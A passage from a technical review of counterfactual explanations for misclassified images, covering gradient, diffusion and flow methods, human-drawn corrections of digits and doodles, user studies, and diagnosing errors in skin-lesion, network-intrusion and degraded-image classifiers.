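For classifiers that have undergone adversarial training, a plain gradient search over pixels gives recognisable changes without a generator. In adversarial training, the training program repeatedly alters images slightly to fool the network and trains it to give the right label anyway.

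A simple linear score shows why adversarial training affects the gradient. Suppose that in images of a 5, ten stroke pixels are brighter than in the average image by 0.8, and 700 mid-grey background pixels are brighter by 0.02. If every pixel has a weight of 1, the stroke adds 8 to the score for a 5 and the background adds 14, so ordinary training tends to use both. If an attacker darkens every pixel by 0.1, the stroke still adds 7, but the background subtracts 56. Adversarial training therefore pushes the background weights towards zero. The gradient of the score consists of the pixel weights, so a search that follows it will then change the stroke and leave the background alone.

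Once a network no longer relies on the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described, changing its prediction takes a pixel change large enough for a person to see, and the gradient is more likely to point towards such a change.

A plain gradient search on an adversarially trained network does not always produce a realistic image. Theobald and colleagues tried this dozens of times on an MNIST network, and many of the results were unconvincing. When they tried to turn a 5 into a 1, the result was noisy and didn't look like any digit. Boreiko and colleagues got clearer results from their search on robust networks, but they used photographs and a different norm.

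DVCE, a method that Augustin and colleagues published in 2022, explains an ordinary classifier using gradients from both that classifier and a separate robust one. When the two gradients differ by more than a fixed angle, DVCE adjusts the robust gradient until it lies within that angle of the ordinary one, then changes the image in the resulting direction. This keeps out much of the noise in the ordinary classifier's gradient, but part of the direction comes from a network that did not make the error.

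### Diffusion and flow models

Most recent methods use stronger generators, such as diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and can turn pure noise into a new picture over many small steps. To edit a photograph, a program adds some noise to it, then uses the model to remove the noise, with the classifier's gradient steering each step towards the target label.

The classifier learned from clean images, so its gradient on a half-noisy one is unreliable. Sobieski and colleagues, whose method repaints only a chosen region, measured how much this matters when changing a zebra into a sorrel, a reddish-brown horse. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. The classifier's raw gradient gave an FID of 46.4. Running the classifier on an estimate of the finished picture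 at each step reduced it to 27.5. Smoothing and rescaling the gradients brought it to 20.2, and starting from the partly noised original instead of a blank region brought it to 16.1.

*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mixes the image with noise once, in proportions of 60 to 40, and keeps that noise level throughout instead of going through a long sequence of levels. In each round, a generator predicts a clean picture in one step, the classifier's gradient on that picture changes the noisy version, and a mask limits the change to the area the classifier is most sensitive to. The program stops when the target label's probability reaches 0.85, or after 15 rounds. It made 1,000 counterfactual faces in 6.4 minutes, about three times as fast as the strongest earlier method.

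The noise level controls how much the program can redraw. On a task that changed whether a classifier saw a face as smiling, 20% noise changed the label in only 87.3% of cases. With 80% noise the rate was 99.9%, but the FID (lower is more realistic) was 12.6, against 1.98 at the standard 40%. Without early stopping, the label changed just as often, but the FID rose to 3.47 and more facial attributes unrelated to smiling changed.

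CounterFlow, by Sevellec and colleagues, edits an image without adding noise to it. A network takes the image, its current label and the target label, and returns a direction in which to change each pixel. The method follows these directions in 40 small steps to produce the changed image. To train the network, Sevellec and colleagues group images by the labels the classifier gives them, pair each image with a similar one from the target group, and teach the network to move from one to the other. A second loss trains the network to make changes that lead the classifier to predict the target label. An autoencoder helps choose the pairs, but after training the method works directly on pixels.

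| Method and task | Label changed | FID (lower is better) | Closeness to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region constraint, zebras and sorrels | 94.7% | 8.0 | similarity 0.88 |
| FiRe, smiling faces | 99.9% | 1.98 | face similarity 0.93 |
| FiRe, chest X-rays with pacemakers | 100% | 17.4 | similarity 0.95 |
| CounterFlow, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 62.5 | FID to the old class 117.0 |
| CounterFlow, MNIST | 99.6% | 105.7 | FID to the old class 3,225 |

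The similarity scores compare the two images' features in another network, and 1 means identical. The FID values aren't comparable between rows because the datasets and comparison sets differ. Sevellec and colleagues compared their results with real images of the target class, while Sobieski and colleagues compared theirs with the original photographs in the zebra experiments. A method that repaints a tenth of each photograph will do well when compared with the originals, partly because it leaves the rest unchanged.

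Letting the edit cover more of the picture usually changes the label more often but makes the result less realistic. When Sobieski and colleagues enlarged the region from 10% to 30% of the photograph and also weakened the classifier's influence, the share of cases in which the label changed rose from 94.7% to 99.7%, but the FID rose from 8.0 to 13.0 and the similarity fell to 0.82.

### Few tests on actual errors

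Almost all of these numbers come from changing labels in general, without singling out misclassified images.

| Method | Tests on misclassified images |
|---|---|
| CEM and prototype guidance | 41 of the 163 digits in Kenny and Keane's comparison, averaged with the rest |
| PIECE | the same 41 digits, and 30 of 60 photographs, averaged with the rest |
| Revise | none in Theobald and colleagues' examples |
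| Counterfactual Attacks | individual digits, with no success rate |
| Region constraint | none among the worked examples, which start from right labels |
| FiRe | no separate results |
| CounterFlow | no separate results |

This gap matters in practice for CounterFlow. Its CIFAR-10 classifier is 94.8% accurate, so it misclassifies about 520 of the 10,000 test images. If the user doesn't name a target label, the program picks one at random from the other nine for each image, so only about 58 of its changes will be corrections.

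A misread image is also an unusual input for the network. When the classifier misreads a 5 as a 3, the network receives that 5 with the instruction to turn a 3 into a 5, which it learned almost entirely from real 3s. The MNIST classifier is 99.9% accurate, so there are very few misread 5s to learn from. The closeness measure compares the result with images of the old class, here 3s, so a correction could score well by resembling other people's 3s, even if it didn't resemble the original 5.

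### Does the picture show the class or the classifier?

The main objection to realistic corrections is that a strong generator may draw what it has learned about the class instead of what the classifier uses. Suppose a classifier labeled a shaky 5 as a 3 because of a speck of dirt in the corner. A generator asked for a 5 may remove the speck and also straighten the strokes. The new image looks convincing and the classifier labels it correctly, but the correction doesn't faithfully show what caused the error. A person comparing the two images would naturally blame the handwriting.

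*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) provides strong evidence that the usual scores can't detect this. The paper's method doesn't use the classifier. It learns from two sets of images which features they share and which are specific to one set, then swaps the specific ones between images. He and Gori used it to add and remove tumours in brain scans, and compared it with methods guided by a classifier. The best of these was ACE, which makes an adversarial perturbation and uses a diffusion model to make it realistic.

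| | Tumour added: label changed | FID | Tumour removed: label changed | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and Gori, no classifier | 95.3% | 27.5 | 91.4% | 37.5 |
| ACE, guided by the classifier | 97.7% | 38.6 | 89.5% | 39.4 |

The edits that ignored the classifier changed its label about as often as ACE's did, and their lower FID indicates that they looked more realistic. A high rate of label change and a low FID are therefore no evidence that an edit shows how the classifier works. ACE's edits stayed much closer to the original pixels, but that doesn't establish that they show how the classifier works either.

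He and Gori present their pictures' independence from the classifier as an advantage, since the pictures don't inherit its biases. That is reasonable if the goal is to see how scans with a tumour differ from scans without one. But independence is a drawback for explaining an error, because the classifier's bias may have caused it.

Qiao and colleagues make a similar choice, but their method does follow the classifier. They split the network's internal features into causal ones, which determine the true label, and spurious ones, which merely accompany it. They penalise any change to the spurious features because, they argue, such changes seldom give people a meaningful explanation, though they accept that the classifier may rely on these features. But like restricting changes to the object, this can hide an error that comes from the background, such as mistaking a husky for a wolf because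 of snow.

The opposite choice also has a drawback. The odd symbol that Theobald and colleagues obtained from Revise was faithful in that it revealed a real weakness of the classifier, but it would not have helped anyone understand a misread digit.

One proposed way to keep a realistic correction tied to the classifier is to allow changes only within a chosen region of the image, as Sobieski and colleagues do. In their example, an unrestricted method turned a jay into a bulbul, another bird, by changing the head, the feathers, the branch and even the copyright caption, so nobody could tell which change mattered. Changing only the head was enough to change the label, and so was changing only the body. This shows that something inside each region changed the label, but the generator may still have redrawn more of the region than necessary.

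A finer check is to find the step at which the label changes. In most of the sequences that Sevellec and colleagues show, the classifier switches to the target label early, and the remaining steps only make the image more convincing. The new label doesn't depend on what the generator draws after the switch, so the image at the switch shows what changed the prediction better than the final image does. Some of the changes before the switch may also be unnecessary. To test this, one would have to undo parts of the change separately and classify the image each time.

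Goldwasser and Hooker measure which attributes an edit changed. They train a simple model to detect each labelled attribute, such as glasses or lipstick, and subtract its output on the original image from its output on the edited one. If the output for glasses rises from 0.1 to 0.8, glasses get a score of 0.7. If a correction meant to add a smile also scores high for lipstick, the classifier may be using lipstick, or the generator may tend to add it regardless. The scores alone can't show which, because they describe only the edit. They also cover only attributes that have labels.

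Changing only the classifier is a more direct test. Sevellec and colleagues did this to show that CounterFlow works with different classifiers. They removed a preparation step from their CIFAR-10 classifier, which cut its accuracy from 94.8% to 86.3%, and retrained CounterFlow for it. The label still changed in 100% of cases, and the FID values changed by less than two points. They count this as a success, but a method that reveals what a classifier uses might produce different images for a less accurate one. FID is calculated over whole sets of images, so individual images may have differed in ways it did not capture.

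A robust classifier made a clearer difference. CounterFlow changed its label in only 83.5% of cases, and the FID to the target class fell from 62.5 to 55.7. Sevellec and colleagues suggest that this classifier offers fewer small, meaningless routes to a new label, so the images that do cross need a larger and more recognisable change. At least some of what CounterFlow draws therefore depends on the classifier. Without the loss that rewards the target label, it still changed the label of 68.9% of the images, which suggests that much of the change comes from what it has learned about the classes. (Even then it had learned from images grouped by the classifier's own labels.)

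*ECINN* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) avoids a separate generator by using an invertible network, a classifier whose internal code preserves the whole image, so that running the network backwards turns any code into an image. To change a 3 into a 5, the method subtracts the average code of the images the network labels 3 from the average code of those it labels 5, then adds a multiple of the difference to the image's code. A formula gives the multiple at which the two labels tie, which produces a "tipping-point" counterfactual. A larger multiple produces a "convincing" one. Both images come from the classifier, so they are not affected by what a second network has learned about how a 5 looks.

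However, every image labelled 3 moves in the same direction within the code, whether it is a real 3 or a 5 misclassified because of a speck. The resulting image therefore shows how the network distinguishes 3s from 5s in general, and may miss what was specific to this error. Invertible networks must also trade classification accuracy against image quality, and the method can't be used to explain the errors of an ordinary classifier that is already in use.

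## How do people correct the same misclassified images?

The methods in the previous section aim for changes that a person would find plausible, but their scores mostly come from other networks rather than from people. Delaney and colleagues gave people misclassified images and a drawing tool, asked them to make the corrections by hand, and compared the results with those of four search methods.

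### Fifty digits and a drawing tool

The classifier was a convolutional network that got 98.93% of the MNIST test digits right and 107 wrong. Delaney and colleagues picked 50 of the errors at random. Forty-two computer science students at University College Dublin then edited all 50, one at a time and in random order.

For each digit, the screen showed the network's label and the correct one. The student could draw, erase, or reset the image. The tool enlarged the digit to a canvas of 600 by 600 pixels, then shrank the edited version back to 28 by 28. Most sessions took about 20 minutes, or less than half a minute per digit.

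Half of the students had to make changes that would "help the program correctly label the image". The other half had to do this with the smallest changes possible.

A second experiment used QuickDraw, a collection of doodles that people drew in 20 seconds each. A network trained on five kinds of doodle (bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas) reached 97.02% accuracy and misclassified 447 doodles. Five people edited 30 of those. Delaney and colleagues call this experiment a pilot, and five participants are too few for it to be much more.

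Min-Edit, CEM, prototype guidance and Revise were each applied to the same 80 images. The first three change pixels directly, and two of them add penalties for unrealistic results. Revise searches a generator's latent codes.

### People redraw, they don't retouch

On MNIST, people changed the images far more than the pixel methods (Min-Edit, CEM and prototype guidance) did, by both L1 and L2. Revise changed them more than people did by L1 and about as much by L2, probably because it uses a generator to redraw the whole digit. The students who had to make the smallest possible changes altered the images less than the other students, but still more than the pixel methods did. The QuickDraw results were similar, but Revise found no correction for many of the doodles.

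Most of the changes people made were nameable parts. When the network misclassified a doodle of a helicopter as a mushroom, people drew rotor blades on it. The search methods made changes too faint to see, except for Revise, which found none. The network also misclassified a doodle of an unfinished pizza as a mushroom, and people drew in the missing part.

People added ink more often than they erased it. Delaney and colleagues connect this with the psychologist Ruth Byrne's observation that people imagining how things could have been different tend to add something to the situation rather than take something away. Methods that only remove segments, such as SEDC, therefore produce the kind of correction that people made less often.

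### How the edits scored

Delaney and colleagues scored the human and computed corrections on five measures of how well they represent the target class. In each cell of the table, the first number is for MNIST and the second for QuickDraw.

| Measure | Min-Edit | CEM | Prototype guidance | Revise | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence (higher is better) | 0.62 / 0.34 | 0.59 / 0.19 | 0.66 / 0.31 | 0.33 / 0.16 | 0.94 / 0.71 |
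| Spread of confidence (lower is better) | 0.33 / 0.21 | 0.33 / 0.13 | 0.30 / 0.21 | 0.23 / 0.03 | 0.11 / 0.15 |
| Resemblance ratio (lower is better) | 1.01 / 1.06 | 1.00 / 1.10 | 1.01 / 1.03 | 1.04 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 1.02 |
| Outlier score (higher is more typical) | 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.32 / 0.12 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
| Usefulness as training data (higher is better) | 42.72 / 41.29 | 43.17 / 41.46 | 49.25 / 45.85 | 45.76 / 49.42 | 50.05 / 55.98 |

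For the first two rows, they ran the classifier many times on each image, randomly switching off different parts of the network each time, and recorded the average confidence and how much the confidence varied. The resemblance ratio comes from Kenny and Keane's comparison, and a value above 1 means the image still looks more like the old class. The outlier score compares how crowded the region around an image is with the regions around its ten nearest neighbours.

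People scored best on every measure for MNIST except the outlier score, where Revise did much better and prototype guidance slightly better. On QuickDraw, people scored best only on mean confidence and usefulness. Revise had the best resemblance ratio, outlier score and spread of confidence, but its scores cover only the doodles it corrected.

The most striking difference is in confidence, but much of it arises because Min-Edit stops near the decision boundary, as in Kenny and Keane's comparison. A search with a larger margin could reach 0.94 without making the image look any more like a real digit. Revise's 0.33 is harder to explain, since Revise is supposed to continue until the label changes. Perhaps many of its images barely got the new label and lost it when parts of the network were turned off.

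Some of the other leads are small. The usefulness score is calculated as in Kenny and Keane's comparison, except that it is a percentage of the 75.57% accuracy that a nearest-neighbour classifier reaches with 50 well-chosen real digits, rather than of its accuracy with the full training set. The human edits therefore gave an accuracy of about 38%, prototype guidance about 37%, and Min-Edit about 32%. Min-Edit hardly changes the digits, so its accuracy is probably close to what the unedited digits would give with their true labels.

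Delaney and colleagues also measured how close each correction was to prototypes, which are real images chosen to represent the target class. They counted two images as closer the more similar the directions in which training on each would push the network's weights. On both datasets, the human edits were closer to the prototypes than the output of any of the four methods. This is better evidence than the confidence scores are that people move an image towards the middle of its class.

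All four methods date from 2017 to 2019. Delaney and colleagues conclude that no current method, including PIECE, matches human corrections well, but they didn't run PIECE. It replaces unusual features with typical ones, so it may be the older method most like what people did. The diffusion and flow methods described earlier mostly came later, and the experiment's results don't apply to them.

### An average of forty-two drawings

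Each search method produced one image per error, whereas the students produced 42. To compare them one to one, Delaney and colleagues averaged the students' edits pixel by pixel and scored the average. This average combined both groups of students, including the half who had to change as little as possible.

Averaging the drawings makes the human changes look smaller than they were. Suppose two people each turn one black pixel white, but choose different pixels. Each perturbation has an L2 length of 1, but in their average both pixels are half bright and the length is 0.71. The finding that people change more than the pixel methods still holds, because scoring each drawing separately would have widened the gap.

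The other results are less certain, because averaging probably helped the human scores. If 35 of the 42 students draw the missing stroke in about the same place and seven make useless edits, the average shows the stroke at 83% of its full strength, and the network will probably read it correctly. The 0.94 is the network's confidence in these averages, and Delaney and colleagues don't report how many single drawings corrected the label. Averaging also cancels out individual quirks, which would bring any set of drawings closer to a prototype. Scoring the 42 edits individually and then averaging the scores would have avoided both problems.

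The experiment also doesn't show what people would change in a photograph. A digit or a doodle consists of a few white or black lines, and almost anyone can add another, but nobody could correct a misclassified photograph of an otterhound with a pen and an eraser in half a minute.

### Nobody saw the classifier respond

The tool let students draw, erase and reset, but Delaney and colleagues don't describe any way for them to run the classifier on the edited image. The students knew that the network had classified a 5 as a 3, and had to guess which edits would change its output.

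The lack of feedback from the network matters most for the group who had to make the smallest changes needed, because they could not find out how much was needed. They could only stop when the digit looked clear enough to them, and the point at which a person sees a clear 5 may be far from the network's decision boundary. The tool also made very faint changes impractical, since it offered a pen and an eraser but no way to brighten a whole area slightly. This group's result shows that people don't find the boundary when they can't see it, but it doesn't show that they reject minimal edits.

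An interactive version is feasible. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) describes an exploratory study of explanations for a bird classifier in which users could change an attribute of the bird and see the picture and explanation update. The explanations were mock-ups prepared by the researchers. A drawing tool connected to a real network would let participants try a stroke, see the scores change, and erase whatever wasn't needed.

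### A better explanation, or just a better digit?

Delaney and colleagues take their results as evidence against minimal edits. In their view, David Lewis's idea of the closest possible world still holds, but people measure closeness by meaning rather than pixels. Adding rotor blades to a helicopter is a single change, however many pixels it takes. If people explain errors this way, a method that returns an invisible speckle gives an explanation that no person would offer.

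But the edits may show only what a good 5 looks like. Two networks could misclassify the same 5 as a 3, one because the top bar is faint and the other because of a speck in the corner. Participants would get the same picture and instructions for both, so they would have no reason to draw different corrections. Their edits therefore can't distinguish the two errors, while a search run on each network could. The high confidence for human-edited images is also unsurprising, because a network that classifies 98.93% of digits correctly will nearly always recognise a neatly redrawn one.

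The second reading fits the procedure better, because the instructions asked participants to help the program label the image, and one natural way to do that is to write the digit more clearly. Delaney and colleagues seem to have noticed part of this problem, since they propose in the later journal version that people and machines differ because their explanations serve different goals. The experiment also recorded only what people draw, which doesn't establish what they would like to receive or what would teach them most about the network.

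Other experiments suggest that people may prefer realistic counterfactuals but learn more from minimal ones. Delaney and colleagues cite work by Förster and colleagues in which people rated counterfactuals from a newer method as more typical, realistic and suitable than those from the method of Wachter and colleagues. They summarise an experiment by Kuhl and colleagues as finding no sign that people could tell the closest counterfactuals from more plausible ones. Yet that paper's title reports better learning from the closest ones, in an abstract setting without images.

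This doesn't make an invisible correction useful to a person, but it does suggest a way to connect the human edits to the classifier. The tool logged the strokes, so one could replay each drawing, run the network after every stroke, and find where the label changes. Undoing the earlier strokes one at a time would then show which were necessary. The result would be a correction made of strokes that people can recognise, tested on the network that made the error.

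### Do counterfactual images help the people who see them?

Researchers rarely show people computed counterfactuals in experiments. Delaney and colleagues cite a survey of 127 papers on counterfactual explanation, of which 36 included user tests and about 7% compared competing methods in such tests. Most of those studies used tabular data.

*The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) describes the largest experiment with pictures, in which 1,150 users of the QuickDraw website saw explanations. The site asks people to draw an object and tries to recognise it. Some users saw other people's drawings of the same object, and some saw similar drawings from other classes, such as pears for someone who had drawn an avocado. When the site failed to recognise a drawing, users who saw drawings of the same object felt they understood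 the system better and rated it as more capable. Drawings from other classes didn't always help, possibly because they surprised people or exposed the system's limits.

Delaney and colleagues count the drawings from other classes as the counterfactuals, so they treat this as a failure for counterfactual explanation. For a misread drawing, though, the examples that share its true label are closer to a corrective counterfactual, and those did help. The comparison is limited because these examples were other people's drawings, not edited versions of the user's own. The study also measured how well people felt they understood the system. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment with a simulated app for diabetics in which counterfactuals didn't improve people's knowledge and people followed the app's advice even when it was wrong, which is a reason for caution.

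Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, tested how well people understood a classifier. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals, built from blocks, that differ in whether one pair of legs points inwards or outwards. In the training images, the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks also varied with the class, so the classifier learned to use them. Participants judged which of five attributes the classifier used. One group saw a grid of 50 images sorted by the classifier's score, and another saw rows of counterfactuals in which one animal gradually turned into the other.

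| Attribute | Relevant to the classifier? | Right answers, plain grid | Right answers, counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | yes | 85.9% | 100.0% |
| Animal colour | yes | 59.2% | 82.3% |
| Block shape | yes | 93.0% | 90.3% |
| Background colour | no | 95.8% | 79.0% |
| Posture | no | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% |

The overall difference was not statistically significant. Counterfactuals clearly helped people notice the colour bias, which was hard to see in the grid, but made them worse at ruling out the background. This is stronger evidence than most in the field because Sixt and colleagues registered their main hypotheses in advance and 192 of the 240 participants gave usable answers.

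The background result supports keeping changes small. The counterfactuals, made by running an invertible classifier backwards, shifted the background about a tenth as much as the animal's colour. Twenty-one people mentioned the shift, and 12 of them wrongly concluded that the background mattered. Freiesleben wanted to prevent this mistake by requiring the closest counterfactual. A realistic correction can mislead people if it also alters a few irrelevant details, even barely visible ones.

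Other studies used counterfactuals to teach people, so they measured what people learned about the classes, not the classifier. Goyal and colleagues taught 26 machine learning graduate students to tell pairs of bird species apart. When some students picked the wrong species, they saw the two regions that the method would exchange, such as the two birds' beaks. These students later classified 78.8% of photographs correctly without help, compared with 74.3% for students who saw a heat map of the region most important to the prediction and 71.1% for students who were told only that they were wrong. Delaney and colleagues' summary gives the first figure as 77.8%, which appears to be an error.

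The lead over the last group reached a confidence level of 87%, and the lead over the heat maps only 51%, both below the usual standard of 95%. Delaney and colleagues estimate that the design needed more than 100 participants. A further nine people with no background in machine learning went from 61.7% without explanations to 72.4% with them, a change in the same direction that adds little evidence.

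*SCOUT* (2020) repeated the idea with a better control. Learners saw the birds with only the counterfactual regions lit, so they couldn't learn from the rest of the picture. They reached 95% accuracy, compared with 77% when the whole bird was lit and 60% when the lit regions were random. Highlighting the right regions seems to help more than showing the whole bird. In both bird studies, the method showed people where to look, and they didn't have to interpret an altered photograph.

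In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) altered photographs using the same kind of search that corrects a classifier. They followed the gradient of an adversarially trained network to raise the true label's score, while limiting the L2 size of the change. People recognised animals more accurately in the altered photographs, and the benefit grew with the size of the change. Ordinary adjustments of light and contrast did not help, although they changed the pixels more.

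They then used such images to teach beginners to recognise moth species, skin lesions and abnormal colon tissue. Training began with easy, strongly altered images and moved towards harder, nearly unaltered ones. When later tested on ordinary images, the learners beat chance by a margin 33% to 72% larger than a control group's. With four classes, where guessing gives 25%, a control group at 55% would correspond to trained learners at about 65% to 77%. The training also involved selecting easier images, so the alterations may account for only part of the gain. In images of one moth species, the search had enlarged the distinctive wing spots. Talbot and colleagues note that perturbations from ordinary networks have no strong effect on people.

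## What can a correction reveal about the cause of an error?

An early attempt to diagnose errors by correcting them came from network security. In *An Adversarial Approach for Explainable AI in Intrusion Detection Systems*, Marino, Wickramasinghe and Manic (2018) trained two classifiers to sort records of network connections into normal traffic, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a computer with requests) and probes (which scan it for weaknesses). A linear classifier labelled 93.6% of the test records correctly, and a small neural network labelled 95.5% correctly. For each misclassified record, the researchers searched for the smallest change that would make the classifier assign the correct label, then averaged the changes over many errors of the same kind.

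### Averaging many corrections

For a misclassified record x with true label y, the search minimises

α · I · H(y, x′) + (x′ − x)ᵀ Q (x′ − x)

where x′ is the changed record. H is the classification loss for the true label, and α is its weight. The second term is a squared distance, and the matrix Q can make some features count for more than others. I is 1 while the label is wrong and 0 once it is right, so the loss stops pushing the record as soon as it crosses the boundary. No feature may leave the range found in the training data.

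The average correction suggested three main reasons why the classifiers mistook normal connections for denial-of-service attacks: many connections to the same computer, few successful logins and short durations. All of these misclassified connections had lasted zero seconds, and the corrections lengthened them. When Marino and colleagues included features that take named values, the search changed the type of service in almost every record. Most of the misclassified connections used a service labelled "private", which the network apparently treated as suspicious.

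Averaging corrections helps because a single correction contains details that matter only for that record. Suppose one correction lengthens a connection by 0.5 and raises the number of bytes sent by 0.3, while another lengthens it by 0.4 and lowers the bytes by 0.3. The average is 0.45 for duration and zero for bytes, so only duration looks relevant to the group. But the zero could come from two real causes that cancel out, if half the connections were suspicious because they sent too few bytes and the other half because they sent too many.

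Averaging the linear classifier's L2 corrections adds almost no information because they differ mainly in strength, as in the four-pixel example. The neural network's profile was similar, so both profiles may show how the classifiers separate the two classes in general rather than what these errors had in common.

The zero durations are more specific, but Marino and colleagues don't report how many correctly classified normal connections also lasted zero seconds. If most did, a short duration may have contributed to the errors, but it can't explain why the classifier got these connections wrong and the others right.

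### Pixels have no names

Network engineers understand features such as "duration" and "service", but Browne and Swift pointed out that single pixels have no such meaning. The same pen stroke also falls on different pixels in different people's handwritten 5s, so averaging a hundred pixel corrections would mostly produce a blur.

Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, address this by correcting predictions through changes in named concepts, such as stripes, snow and blurriness. They collected photographs with and without each of 170 concepts, usually 100 of each. For each concept, they trained a simple linear classifier on the network's internal description of the photographs, which is the list of numbers its last layer uses to assign a label. Each classifier gives a direction in which the description changes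 as the concept becomes stronger. They kept the 168 concepts that these classifiers could recognise with at least 70% accuracy.

To explain an error, the search adds or subtracts a few concepts until the network gives the correct label. It cannot add a concept that is already present, remove one that is absent, or add more of a concept than the example photographs contain. When the network classified a zebra as an African hunting dog, the correction added stripes and removed polka dots.

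The result is easy to read but limited to causes on the list. The method also changes the network's internal description of the photograph rather than the photograph itself, so, as with region exchange, the correction may not match any picture.

*Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes* (Gulshad, Akata and colleagues, 2019) examines the opposite change, in which a correct prediction becomes wrong. The researchers attacked a bird classifier and used a second model to name the attributes the classifier then detected. After the attack, the second model described a painted bunting with a red belly and a blue head as having a white belly and a white head, and the classifier called it a herring gull. Because these errors came from deliberate attacks, they may not resemble the mistakes a classifier makes on unaltered photographs.

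### A correction need not undo the cause

Even a correction made up of clearly named changes can fail to identify the cause of an error, because several different changes can usually outweigh that cause. In the same way, aspirin can lower a fever that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin.

In the four-pixel image, for example, the pixels add 0.4, −0.8, 0.25 and 0.1 to the true label's lead over the predicted one, and a constant subtracts another 0.45, which leaves the true label 0.5 behind. The second pixel lowers the lead most, but the smallest L1 correction leaves it unchanged and brightens the first pixel, which already favours the true label, because the first pixel has the largest weight. For the 5 misread as a 3, a search could similarly thicken a stroke that was already clear enough and leave in place the speck of dirt that caused the error.

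It is therefore better to treat a correction as a clue to the cause of the error. What to look for depends on whether the evidence in the image was missing, misleading or degraded, or whether the "true" label was wrong.

### Missing or misleading evidence

If an image lacks the evidence for its true label, or contains evidence for two labels, a useful correction should strengthen a feature of the true class or weaken one of the wrong class. People who see the original without its label should also find it hard to classify.

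In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that look like it. For each photograph, a generative network trained alongside the classifier produced two versions, one that the classifier labelled benign and one it labelled malignant. Dermatologists then described how the two differed.

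In one case, the smartphone app Scanoma classified a benign lesion as malignant. Judging by the counterfactual images, it did so because of dark pigment and an irregular pigment network. The dermatologists on the team found the lesion worrying for the same reasons and would have ordered a biopsy, so a competent doctor might make the same mistake.

Such ambiguity appears to be common. Dermatologists score seven features of a lesion on a standard checklist. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a count from one public collection, in which 30.3% of the images have the same seven scores as an image with a different diagnosis.

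When something in the surroundings misleads the classifier, the correction should change the surroundings and can leave the object alone, as SEDC did with the cloud behind the beacon. In another of Scanoma's false alarms, the counterfactual images differed in both the surrounding skin and the lesion's pigment. The app had apparently treated the lack of prominent skin grooves as a sign of melanoma. Because both features changed together, the images can't show whether either was enough on its own.

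A third case doesn't fit either description well, because the classifier, ModelDerm, used a relevant feature in the wrong direction. It labelled a melanoma benign, and the version of the image it labelled malignant had lighter pigment, more redness and less hair on the surrounding skin. Dermatologists normally treat dark pigment as a sign of melanoma.

Nobody knows for certain what caused these errors, but Abid and colleagues checked their method on errors whose causes they had planted. They trained classifiers on five kinds of animal in 20 set-ups, and in each set-up one animal always appeared with a particular object or setting. If every dog in the training photographs is in snow, the classifier will tend to misclassify a dog on grass, and the right explanation is the missing snow. They report that the method identified the planted shortcut from a single misclassified image. This is stronger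 evidence than the skin cases, though a shortcut present in every training photograph of a class is probably easier to find than one present in a third of them.

### Poor image quality

When blur, noise or bad lighting causes the error, the correction should change the whole picture in the same way, for example by making it darker. *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2025) tests whether computed corrections do this, using one classifier for regions of a simulated lunar landscape and another for German speed limit signs.

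Each test set contained 600 images with known defects, 100 of each kind. Five kinds were altered brightness, altered contrast, altered saturation, added noise and pixelation. The sixth was unfamiliar content, such as an astronaut on the lunar surface or a speed limit that was not in the training data. All 600 images had low "competency", a score that multiplies the classifier's confidence by the estimated probability that the image resembles its training data. The images were not necessarily misclassified, and the search for corrections tried to raise the competency score rather than produce the true label.

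A gradient search over pixels reached a high score for 80.0% of the lunar images and 98.3% of the signs. But it often added unrealistic marks or made changes too faint to see, and Pohland and Tomlin conclude that it generally didn't address the real defect. For example, an overexposed picture could get a high score and still be overexposed.

Searching an autoencoder's codes worked better, succeeding for 98.3% of the lunar images and all of the signs. The resulting images often had normal brightness, less noise or no astronaut. The test favours this method somewhat, because the competency score depends on how well the same autoencoder can rebuild an image. The autoencoder was also trained on clean images, so it tends to remove defects whether or not they affected the classifier. That did no harm here, because Pohland and Tomlin had added each defect on purpose.

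They then asked LLaMA 3.2, a language model that accepts images, to name the defect, and judged its answers by hand. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model saw only the original image and when it also saw the counterfactual image from the code search.

| Defect | Lunar, original only | Lunar, with counterfactual | Signs, original only | Signs, with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
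| Unfamiliar content | 8 | 25 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness | 1 | 10 | 4 | 21 |
| Contrast | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Saturation | 1 | 14 | 0 | 12 |
| Noise | 6 | 73 | 10 | 64 |
| Pixelation | 91 | 85 | 98 | 81 |
| Average | 18.8 | 35.8 | 19.0 | 29.8 |

Noise accounts for about two-thirds of the average gain on the lunar images and more than four-fifths on the signs. The language model may have scored high on pixelation without a counterfactual only because it gave pixelation as the cause for most images. After further training on examples with the right explanations, it identified nearly every defect correctly, with or without a counterfactual. Pohland and Tomlin didn't test whether people would do better than the language model, but they suggest this for future work.

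### Wrong labels

If the official label is wrong and the classifier is right, the "correction" spoils a correct prediction. If someone recorded a clear 3 as a 5, for example, the correct prediction would count as an error, and the search would try to make the network classify the image as a 5. A realistic correction would have to erase strokes that plainly belong to a 3, which would be a sign that the label may be wrong, but a faint pixel change could alter the prediction without revealing the problem.

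The easiest check is to show the original image to people who know neither its label nor the classifier's prediction. If they agree with the classifier, there is probably no error to explain. SEDC's failures with photographs labelled "mouse" are a milder version of this problem, because the photographs also contained the desk that the network had named.

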